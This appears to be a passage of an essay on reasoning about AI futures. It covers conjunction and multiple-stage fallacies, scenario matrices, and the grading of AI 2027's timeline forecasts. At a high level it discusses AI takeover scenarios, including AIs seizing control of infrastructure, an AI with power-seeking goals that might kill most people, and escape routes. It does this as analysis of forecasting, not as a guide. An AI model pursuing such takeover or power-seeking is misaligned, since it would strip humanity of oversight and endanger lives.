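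Suppose a writer has five stories in which different companies lead the race, and no two can both come true. If each has a 4% chance and all five end with an AI in control, that ending has at least a 20% chance. It could be higher, since unwritten stories may end the same way. An outcome can therefore be quite probable even though every story about it is improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that almost all paths share one ending. Five stories at 4% each are not nearly enough to support that claim.

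Writers can add the probabilities of different stories only if the stories exclude one another. A story in which an American company leads and one in which the AI escapes through a power station could both come true, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice. The two endings of *AI 2027* do exclude each other, because the committee can't vote both to keep using Agent-4 and to stop. Since the endings share everything up to that vote, the shared part must be at least as likely as the two endings combined.

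### Why detail persuades

People often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the **conjunction fallacy** in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In 1982, they tested for it among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

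One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The first group's average answer was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.) An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension, since every future with both includes a suspension. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American consumption, but a 0.36% chance to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

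*Conjunction Fallacy*, a reference entry on LessWrong, argues that each group in Istanbul saw only one statement, so the first group had no reason to think about an invasion. This is its reply to the common objection that people read the shorter statement as "suspension but no invasion". A better objection is that an invasion of Poland may really have been the most likely cause of a break, and the first group hadn't thought of it. The longer statement would then have given the second group useful information. This could explain the gap without any faulty reasoning by the second group, but the first group's estimate would have been too low. Either way, the forecasters' estimates depended on which story they had heard.

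Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations seems quite likely after a Soviet invasion of Poland. The forecasters let that impression raise their estimate for the whole story, instead of separately accounting for how unlikely the invasion was.

In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman with a smuggling conviction to 171 students, who ranked several possible findings of a police investigation by probability. When the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23% ranked this above the possibility that he was a drug addict. When it said that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes an act seem more likely when the motive explains the act, is fairly likely in itself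 and isn't the first thing a reader would think of. Novelists look for motives like that, but a forecaster who finds one should be suspicious of how convincing it makes the story.

The error persists when money is at stake. In a betting game, 125 students chose a sequence of die rolls and won $25 if it came up. 65% chose a longer sequence over a shorter one contained in it, even though the shorter one would have won whenever the longer one did. But when the researchers showed another group an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct one. A writer can make the same comparison by putting the full story beside its ending alone and checking that the story's probability is no higher than the ending's.

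Later psychologists have disputed how deep the error goes, as the behavioural economist Jason Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the conjunction fallacy and similar biases can largely disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description. Asking about frequencies probably helps people notice that one group contains the other. It would have helped less in Istanbul, where nobody saw both statements. A writer who has both statements can still ask, "Out of 1,000 ways the next decade could go, how many include a suspension? How many of those include an invasion?"

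### Imagining too many futures

Writing several stories instead of one can also mislead, because the probabilities a writer gives them may add up to more than 1. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, saw this happen in his long study of expert political forecasting. According to Collins's review of Tetlock's book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, around the time Quebec was voting on whether to leave. These added up to 1.0, as they should. The experts then gave probabilities for more detailed branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. These totals averaged 1.58, although the branches were alternatives and should also have added up to 1.0.

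The exercise did the most harm to the better forecasters. Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were usually more accurate, but in this exercise their totals rose to 2.09. Their willingness to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously, which normally helped them, made every branch look likely. *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, adds that the worst affected were foxes who specialised in the subject. Tetlock found the same problem with scenarios about Japan's economy. In both cases, the experts raised their probabilities for things that never happened.

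Even with the numbers scaled back to 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to about the level of the hedgehogs'. To see how this can happen, suppose an expert gives Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. The expert then imagines four ways it could break up and gives each 15%, without lowering the 70%. The total is now 130%. Scaling it back to 100% raises the chance of a break-up from 30% to 60/130, or 46%, because the expert described a break-up in four stories and staying together in only one.

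A writer can avoid this by first deciding how likely the ending is, then dividing that probability among the stories that lead to it. If a new story seems to have a 15% chance, the probabilities of the others have to fall by a combined 15 percentage points, unless the writer has a reason to change the total.

Training can reduce some of these errors. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. The organisers also tried a scenario-based version of the training, which included a warning against probabilities that add up to more than 1. But such tournaments use questions that are answered soon enough for the forecasts to be scored, and forecasters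 can't practise that way on the transition.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities along a chain often leads to the opposite error. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and thought he had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%, and he won it.

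Yudkowsky calls this mistake the **multiple-stage fallacy**. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* says that 2% might have been reasonable in August 2015. The clearer mistake was to assume that a candidate who had survived the first four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two. Surviving those four was evidence that Silver's view of the race was wrong.

Such evidence can change a result substantially. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI is easy to build. If it is easy, each of eight steps towards it has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 50% chance. The first step then has a 72.5% chance, the average of the two. If you use 72.5% for every step, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.725^8, or about 8%. But each success makes it more likely that AI is easy to build, so after seven successes the eighth step has about a 94% chance. The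 chance that all eight succeed is actually the average of 0.95^8 and 0.5^8, which is about 33%.

Two other mistakes make the estimate too low. People tend to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so they can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If a writer splits each of the eight steps in the takeover story into two and gives all sixteen 80%, the story's probability falls from 17% to 3%, even though the story hasn't changed. Each half-step would need about 89% to keep the total at 17%. People also treat optional steps as necessary, as in the story where the AI could win whether or not the safety team found any evidence.

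Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this method. Jeff Kaufman defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One of Yudkowsky's bad examples had been Kaufman's estimate of his own chances of being revived after cryonic freezing. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and saw no serious alternative route to revival. He also pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the completion rates for each stage, and get fairly good results.

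The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about how well people estimate the probabilities they put into it. A business can measure how many visitors complete each stage, but nobody can do that for the transition, and Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine having really seen several surprising steps succeed. Writing out the steps is still useful for finding the step a reader doubts most. But if the probabilities multiply to a tiny number, the writer should check whether success in the early steps would make the later ones much more likely before treating the ending as nearly impossible.

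*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to an ending can make it look too likely, just as listing many steps can make it look too unlikely. Suppose an AI could take control in ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If someone finds 2% uncomfortably low and gives each route 10% instead, the answer becomes about 65%.

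### Sets of stories

Companies and governments have used sets of scenarios for decades, usually without attaching probabilities. The best-known examples come from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his fellow planners there wrote several accounts of the future oil market. In some of them, exporting countries held back supply and the price jumped, as happened in October 1973. This is weak evidence that scenarios predict well, because writing several incompatible stories gives planners several chances to be right. The planners mainly wanted Shell's managers to think through a shock before it came.

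Scenario planners today usually use a two-by-two matrix. They choose two important uncertainties, take two extreme outcomes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. Dalhousie University's *How scenario planning could help Canadian policymakers deal with American political chaos* (2024) combines liberal or protectionist American trade policy with an economic boom or a deep recession. For each world, the planners ask what could go badly wrong and what opportunities there would be, then give it a name. They make the four worlds extreme so that nobody can stay comfortable. They then decide how to judge policies, given that any of the four could happen.

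Tetlock and the scenario researcher J. Peter Scoblic think planners should combine such stories with forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports their view that scenarios are often too broad to act on, while forecasts cover too little. A planner could write several stories about how a pandemic might change the world, then ask forecasters narrow questions whose answers would show which story was unfolding. Nobody would have to estimate how likely a whole story is, which is the task the experts in Istanbul and the foxes got wrong.

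In 1998, Mitchell Porter proposed a much larger matrix for the singularity. He would collect every available scenario, including those in which no singularity happens, and look for the assumptions that distinguish them. The questions those assumptions answer would become the axes. Every scenario would have a cell, and an empty cell would show a kind of story that nobody had written. Ten yes-or-no questions would produce 1,024 cells. Some would have to stay empty because their answers contradict each other, but a writer who couldn't fill a cell would have to find out why.

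Vinge replied that ordinary planners often do best with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. But he found Porter's larger table attractive for the singularity, and joked that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. He remarked that his own conjectures in the discussion contradicted one another, as scenarios naturally do. A writer exploring the table needs stories that can't all be true, though it would be incoherent for a forecaster to give them all high probabilities.

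### The branch without a singularity

Vinge explored the other half of Porter's table in a February 2007 talk on long-term thinking. In his notes, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he assumed no singularity and no faster-than-light travel, and worked out what might follow. He did this without claiming that the assumption was likely, and warned anyone who found the notes out of context that he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

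In Vinge's scenario, people never learn to write software that makes full use of better hardware. Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips, manufacturers slow down, and basic research into new materials stagnates. By 2040, elderly nerds wander their care homes asking what happened to the singularity. Vinge called these years the Age of Failed Dreams, a phrase from his fiction.

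He then described three ways that history could continue.

| Scenario | What happens | Vinge's view |
|---|---|---|
| A Return to MADness | Large nuclear powers again threaten each other with total destruction, perhaps under environmental stress. | Very plausible, and could end civilisation |
| The Golden Age | Population falls peacefully, everyone becomes well off, and some people live for centuries. | Some present trends support it |
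| The Wheel of Time | Disasters knock civilisation down, and it recovers, again and again. | Much more plausible than the Golden Age |

These stories cover tens of thousands of years, so Vinge drew them without a time axis. He plotted technological power against population, and each story became a path across the same diagram. This method suits a writer who knows roughly what kinds of events to expect but not when they will happen.

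Vinge admitted he couldn't estimate some of the most important quantities, such as how quickly humanity would recover from a collapse. He thought people learn such things best from experience, and humanity has only one history to learn from. One of his reasons for settling space was that many separate societies could compare their histories by radio. The software failure he imagined looks far less likely after the AI progress of the 2020s, but his three later stories don't depend on it. A writer could have a war or a treaty stop AI development instead.

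The talk also shows that the future is unpredictable even without a singularity. Vinge's three stories range from a civilisation of people who live for centuries to one that may destroy itself, so a forecaster still needs several branches.

### A small matrix for the transition

Suppose next that the transition does happen. Almost everything else in the story depends on whether it is fast or slow and whether one superintelligence ends up without rivals. Vinge suggested in 2005 that a "soft takeoff" would take years, and that people might even argue about when it began and ended. The table follows Ines, a harbour pilot who guides ships into port, through all four combinations.

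| | One superintelligence without rivals | Several of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Many years** | *The Slow Handover.* Every year the port lets the same AI make a few more decisions. Ines retires before anyone notices that nobody can overrule it. | *The Busy Harbour.* AIs bid against each other for berths. Ines earns her living as a witness whom they all accept. |
| **Less than a year** | *The Quiet Monday.* Ines returns from a fortnight's holiday to a port that no longer takes orders from people. | *The Scramble.* Rival AIs seize cranes, fuel and ships within weeks. Ines has to decide whose instructions to follow. |

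Using the same character in all four worlds makes them easier to compare. In the Busy Harbour, the writer needs to know what a human witness is worth to an AI and what would happen to her income if AIs found a cheaper way to trust one another. In the Slow Handover, she might get a pension or nothing, depending on what the winning AI wants.

The writer can use the chain rule to give each story a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a fast transition has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 70% chance of leaving a single winner. A slow transition has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of leaving a single winner. The Quiet Monday then gets 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, the Scramble 12%, the Slow Handover 18% and the Busy Harbour 42%, which add up to 100%. The second question needs a separate answer for each speed, because multiplying the overall 46% chance of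 a single winner by the 40% chance of a fast transition would give the Quiet Monday only 18%.

All four figures assume that the transition happens. If the writer gives it an 80% chance, they have to multiply each figure by 0.8 and assign the remaining 20% to futures where it doesn't happen, like the ones in Vinge's talk.

### What the branches leave out

The matrix leaves out some possible futures, though it looks complete. A transition of a year or two would fall between the two rows, but the writer can fix that by moving the line. The columns are harder to fix. The network of merging and splitting minds that Vinge imagined in the 1990s is neither one superintelligence nor several, and "how many are there?" may have no useful answer. Adding a third column wouldn't help, because the question comes from a world in which minds don't merge.

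Even when the categories remain valid, events may not follow any of the stories in them. *Scenario planning*, a LessWrong post, notes that what happens is usually a mixture of several scenarios. There is also some evidence that knowledge of the present is less useful after a drastic change. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared experts with other forecasters on long-range questions. Assuming that Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022 increased the experts' advantage, but assuming that a nuclear war had happened before then eliminated it. The transition would probably change the world more than either event.

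The writer should therefore reserve some probability for futures that fit none of the stories. Suppose the writer sets aside 20%, reduces the probabilities of the four stories in proportion, and then asks whether people will still choose their governments ten years after the transition.

| Story | Chance of the story | Chance that people still choose governments | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
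| The Slow Handover | 14.4% | 30% | 4.3% |
| The Busy Harbour | 33.6% | 60% | 20.2% |
| The Quiet Monday | 22.4% | 10% | 2.2% |
| The Scramble | 9.6% | 20% | 1.9% |
| None of these | 20% | Unknown | 0 to 20% |

The four stories contribute about 29%. The futures outside them could add between 0 and 20%, so the writer's answer is a range of about 29 to 49%. Unlike a single number, this range shows how much of the uncertainty comes from stories nobody has thought of.

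No formula gives the right size for this reserve. A reserve of 100% amounts to the strong claim, and a reserve of zero implies that the writer has thought of everything. A rough test is to show the list to someone else and ask for a future that isn't on it. If they quickly name one that seems as likely as the Scramble, the reserve is probably too small.

When someone thinks of a new story, its probability should normally come out of the reserve. Suppose a friend suggests that all the superintelligences leave Earth and never return, and the writer gives this a 3% chance, with a 90% chance that people would then still choose their governments. The reserve falls to 17%, and the range narrows to 31–48%. However many stories the friend suggests, the total stays at 100%, which Tetlock's foxes failed to ensure with their own probabilities.

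## Checking a story against events

Anyone can compare a story with dates and numbers to what happens, whereas no single event can show that a probability of 31–48% was wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues made *AI 2027* specific partly so that it could be checked this way, and by late 2026 they had graded it twice. Enough time has also passed to check Kokotajlo's earlier scenario and some of Vinge's predictions from the 1990s.

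### Turning a story into a speed

The AI Futures Project, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), describes a method with four steps:

1. Write down one detailed path that you expect events to follow.
2. Wait.
3. Compare the path with events. If they are going in roughly the same direction, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story.
4. Move your remaining dates earlier or later to match.

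In February 2026 the team applied this method to its predictions for 2025. The quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in the story, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was 72% when the story came out, and the team predicted 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Other forecasters also guessed too high. They predicted 88% by the end of the year in a survey, and the result was 81%.

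The story's clearest success was its revenue prediction. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion two months after publication, but OpenAI took about six months to reach that value.

A wrong forecast of benchmark scores needn't change anyone's view of when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that someone who considers benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away.

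The predictions without numbers were harder to grade. The team had written that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and judged this broadly accurate. It admitted that some of its descriptions of how companies train AIs were already true when it published them. It had predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimated the lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how anyone could grade this prediction, since the companies were ahead in different areas and the team hadn't named a leader.

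Another prediction was that AIs in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as they had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote to the story had excluded cases where users prompted the behaviour, and Grok's users were only partly responsible, so the team couldn't say whether the prediction had failed.

### How the average changes the answer

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the team's 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Averaging within each category first and then across categories gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

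Suppose, for example, that all seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace and the other eight are at half pace. The average of the 15 predictions is 73%. If computing power is instead treated as one of five equally weighted categories, the average is 60%.

The team preferred to average by category because it was less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AIs could do with it. This is a good reason, and it led the team to the less flattering number. But the forecast dates depend on which average is used. In the story, AIs automate coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reach superintelligence at the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, they would automate coding after 32 months and reach superintelligence after 51.

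| Pace of reality | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest average by category) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% (the team's main figure) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% (mean of all predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of all predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The team then moved its own range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

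A writer can avoid some of this trouble by deciding how to average the results before they come in and by recording the exact prediction. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete was 104% of the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of the team's model, but 66% when measured against a graph the team had published with an error in it.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70 to 90%. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer lowered the average. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from this change.

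They also reported a larger failure. In the story's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting chips a priority. As far as the team could tell, this hadn't happened.

An event like that doesn't fit easily into a measure of speed. In August 2026, no one could tell whether China would wake up six months late or never. The host of Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast interview about the scenario, had expected that if a predicted event didn't happen on time, the team would say the general trend was still consistent with the story. The team has been more open than that, since it published numbers that counted against it. But almost any miss can pass for a delay unless the writer says in advance how late an event can be before the prediction counts as wrong.

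### How the authors' dates moved

The team's forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI had been changing for years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates, by which they thought there was an even chance that AIs would match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
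|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that a "doom timeline" had slipped by about three years. The team objected that such articles compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with something close to a median in the new one.

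The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next few years 15%. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. Someone who compares the two dates will report a delay of almost three years, though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. The median is often later because many things can cause delays. *AI 2027*'s reply to its critics gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 66%.

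When the story came out, *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about one future in five would go faster. On that reading, the team expected events to move at somewhat less than 100% of the story's pace. Few readers will remember that caveat when the title contains a year, so a writer who puts a date in the title should print the median beside it.

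During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The team now mostly discussed an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AIs were completing longer coding tasks sooner than the team had expected, and a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the standard he thought an AI would have to meet. By August, Lifland and colleagues gave Kokotajlo's median as November 2027. The grading of *AI 2027* had moved it by only one month, because his other methods already gave similar dates.

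The largest change came in November. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the story. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers.

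Events were behind the story's schedule on most measures in August, but in November they were ahead of it on the measure that drives the plot. An average across measures can hide such differences. After the February grading, a critic writing in Second Thoughts noted that, by the team's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the story had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The critic was right that these measures weren't equally important, though in November that counted in the story's favour because the measure ahead of schedule was the one most important to the plot.

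The November estimate is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that anyone who had listened to the companies describe their own progress should have moved their dates months earlier.

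### The curve behind the first dates

Critics of the original forecast objected mainly to its assumption that the length of coding tasks AIs could complete would double ever faster. This assumption made the predicted date depend very little on what AIs could already do. Peter Johnson, one of the first to raise the problem, said that the model would predict human-level AI within a few years even from "a sloth with an abacus". The blogger titotal later wrote a long critique of the model. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of that critique argued that nothing justified the shape of this accelerating curve.

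The *AI 2027* team admitted that it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but still thought accelerating progress was a real possibility, supported by recent data. A second forecast had influenced the team's views more. It was based on how long AIs would take to get from good benchmark scores to useful work, and it depended much less on the curve.

A model of present-day AI doesn't have to work for sloths, but given the reply, the curve-based forecast depends more on an argument about acceleration than on measurements of today's AIs. Lifland told Filan that he had accepted some of titotal's specific points and changed the model, but rejected almost all of the arguments against making such forecasts at all.

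In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In November 2026, METR reported a much larger speed-up than the new model had predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in use, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

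The critics had found real faults, and correcting them seems to have made the forecast worse on this point. This can happen when a model's errors partly cancel out. So if a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, the date alone won't show that the original curve was right. The team now expects 2027 mainly because of METR's measurement, which didn't exist when the team chose the title.

### Kokotajlo in 2021 and Vinge in the 1990s

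Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, it correctly predicted the rise of chatbots and of AIs that write out their reasoning before they answer. It also predicted that companies would improve results by using more computing power on each answer, that single training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. All of these were established facts by late 2026. However, one member of the team has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

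In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo attributed the success to having followed the field for years and knowing the trends. He thought dozens of other people could have done as well if they hadn't been busy building AI or trying to make it safe. The post took him about two months of half-time work.

People mostly remember old forecasts that came true. If a thousand people had published scenarios in 2021, the best scenario would look impressive in 2026 even if everyone had guessed. Kokotajlo says that very few people write such scenarios, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But one good result isn't enough to tell how often he would succeed.

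A bet is a fairer test because both sides agree on the terms beforehand. The researcher Jan Kulveit has bet that *AI 2027* will be less accurate than "What 2026 Looks Like". He pays $800 if he loses and gets $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure. The judges will come from a list that includes Philip Tetlock and the three best AIs available when the bet ends in April 2028.

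Vinge made a looser prediction in his 1993 essay, writing that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005. Whether it will come by 2030 is still open, because in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues still treated AIs that beat top human experts at virtually everything as a future development, with a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

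Vinge's range looks better now than it did for most of the time since he gave it. Kokotajlo's median in 2018 was about 40 years after the end of the range, and Lifland's in 2021 was 30 years after it. Both have since moved most or all of the way to Vinge's view. His range was therefore reasonable by the standards of later specialists, but only events can show whether it was right. His word "surprised" also leaves his confidence unclear. A singularity in 2032 would count much more heavily against someone who had given the range 99% than against someone who had given it 70%.

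In 1998 Vinge named two signs that the singularity was approaching. One was software that is non-deterministic and resembles biology, and such software has clearly appeared. Engineers train language models instead of writing out their rules, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that researchers can't simply look inside such a network to see its goals, and have to run experiments on its behaviour, much as psychologists do with people.

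Vinge's other sign was lasting technological unemployment. People who lose their jobs to machines have usually found other work eventually, and many will still be able to until AIs can do nearly every job. Lifland and colleagues don't think AIs can do all office work yet, so the full version of this sign hasn't arrived. A partial version would be hard to recognise in late 2026 because it takes years to find out whether lost jobs are coming back.

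Neither sign would prove much alone. Software could become as messy as biology and then stop improving well short of superhuman intelligence. A sign is more useful when it would be less likely to appear if the prediction were false, which makes Vinge's second sign more useful than his first.

### What a good start can show

The two endings of *AI 2027* are identical until October 2027, and every prediction the team has graded comes from before that date, so the results support both endings equally. A reader who first thought the extinction ending twice as likely as the hopeful one should still think so, however many predictions about revenue and chips prove correct. Correct predictions do raise the probability of both endings relative to stories in which AI stalls in 2025.

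The same reasoning applies to smaller parts of the story. An early prediction that comes true is evidence for a later claim if the same cause produces both outcomes. Correctly predicting how many chips a developer owns, for example, gives little support to a claim about its AI's goals.

| Later claim in the story | What it depends on | What events up to late 2026 show |
|---|---|---|
| AIs automate coding. | Trends in computing power and AI skill | A good deal, because these trends are already visible |
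| AI makes research many times faster. | How much extra AI labour helps when chips are scarce | Something, because METR has measured the first part of the speed-up |
| Superintelligence follows within months. | Whether any part of research stays slow | Very little |
| The AI wants power and knowledge for their own sake. | How training shapes goals | Nothing from the graded numbers |
| The AI kills almost everyone. | Its goals, and what it would cost to let people live | Nothing from the graded numbers |

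The step from faster research to superintelligence is the hardest to place. Steve Newman, whose criticism the *AI 2027* team discusses, noted that the story squeezes about a hundred years of research at human speed into roughly one year. This works only if every part of the research speeds up enormously, because any part that doesn't will hold up the rest.

The team endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is left that only slow humans can do. A shortage of chips for experiments could still hold the AIs back, but choosing experiments better might make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. METR's figure of 1.7 can't settle this, because it comes from a period when humans still did part of the work, and Newman's bottleneck might not appear until the speed-up is much larger.

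Evidence about goals has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on how AIs behave when their instructions conflict with what their training rewarded. Lifland told Filan that he gives less than a 50% chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and that many of the co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Keeping some humans alive would take few of such an AI's resources, so it might do so if it cared about them even slightly. A forecast that correctly predicts an AI takeover could therefore still be wrong about human extinction.

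Politics is the only part of the later story that has had a relevant test, and the team did poorly. The main ending depends on the American and Chinese governments responding to AI in particular ways through 2029, and by August 2026 the team's first big prediction about the Chinese government had apparently failed. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that for American politics the team had asked think-tank staff and congressional aides what would happen, found that nobody knew, and used its best guess. A reader who trusts the team's forecasts about coding has no reason to trust its forecasts about diplomacy as much.

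### Stories that change what they describe

One of those guesses was that Vice President JD Vance would win the 2028 election. In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* was published, Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview when he talked about an AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report. Unlike a prediction of an eclipse, a Singularity story can affect the events it describes, because a politician who has read about an arms race may start one or try to prevent one.

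In the Reboot interview, Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, mainly argued that a smooth story by people with good forecasting records makes its events look inevitable, so readers feel the future is happening to them. A friend of hers who worked on AI safety had found the story discouraging. Huang wanted the team to show where people could have changed the outcome, and to publish its policy advice alongside the story.

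Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he could imagine companies quoting the story to raise money, or to justify cutting corners on safety because China was close behind. This worry "does keep me up at night a bit", he said. But he thought companies would find some excuse to do what they already wanted, and that the public needed to know where things were heading. He said it would be silly to keep quiet about a bus heading for a cliff in case the driver speeds up.

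The two halves of his reply seem to conflict, since a story too weak to speed companies up may also be too weak to slow them down. Both can be true if the story affects different people differently. Company leaders had made up their minds before they read it, while most voters and many politicians hadn't. Vance is a hard case for this defence, because he has the power to act and the subject that apparently stayed with him was the race. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence, and an author with readers in the White House should take that seriously. *AI 2040*, which describes what the team wants governments to do, came out 15 months after the story that was meant to alarm them.

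Sun raised another way a story could fulfil itself, which is that an AI trained on internet text about AIs taking over might learn to behave the same way. Kokotajlo answered that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depended on their removal. He compared this to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket, where the engineers should take them out but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board.

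A story can also help prevent the events it describes. Suppose an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse by spring, and the city replaces its cracked beams. When the bridge is still standing in spring, anyone who remembers only the date will think the engineer was wrong. Similarly, if *AI 2027* helps persuade governments to slow AI down, 2027 may pass without an intelligence explosion, and the story will look like a failed forecast even though its warning worked.

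The engineer can protect herself by saying that the bridge will collapse unless somebody repairs it. Similarly, the *AI 2027* team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the team's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Before August 2026 the team hadn't been clear about this. Its published notes implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some members were assuming there wouldn't be any. If governments had slowed AI development that spring, nobody could have said whether the forecasts had failed.

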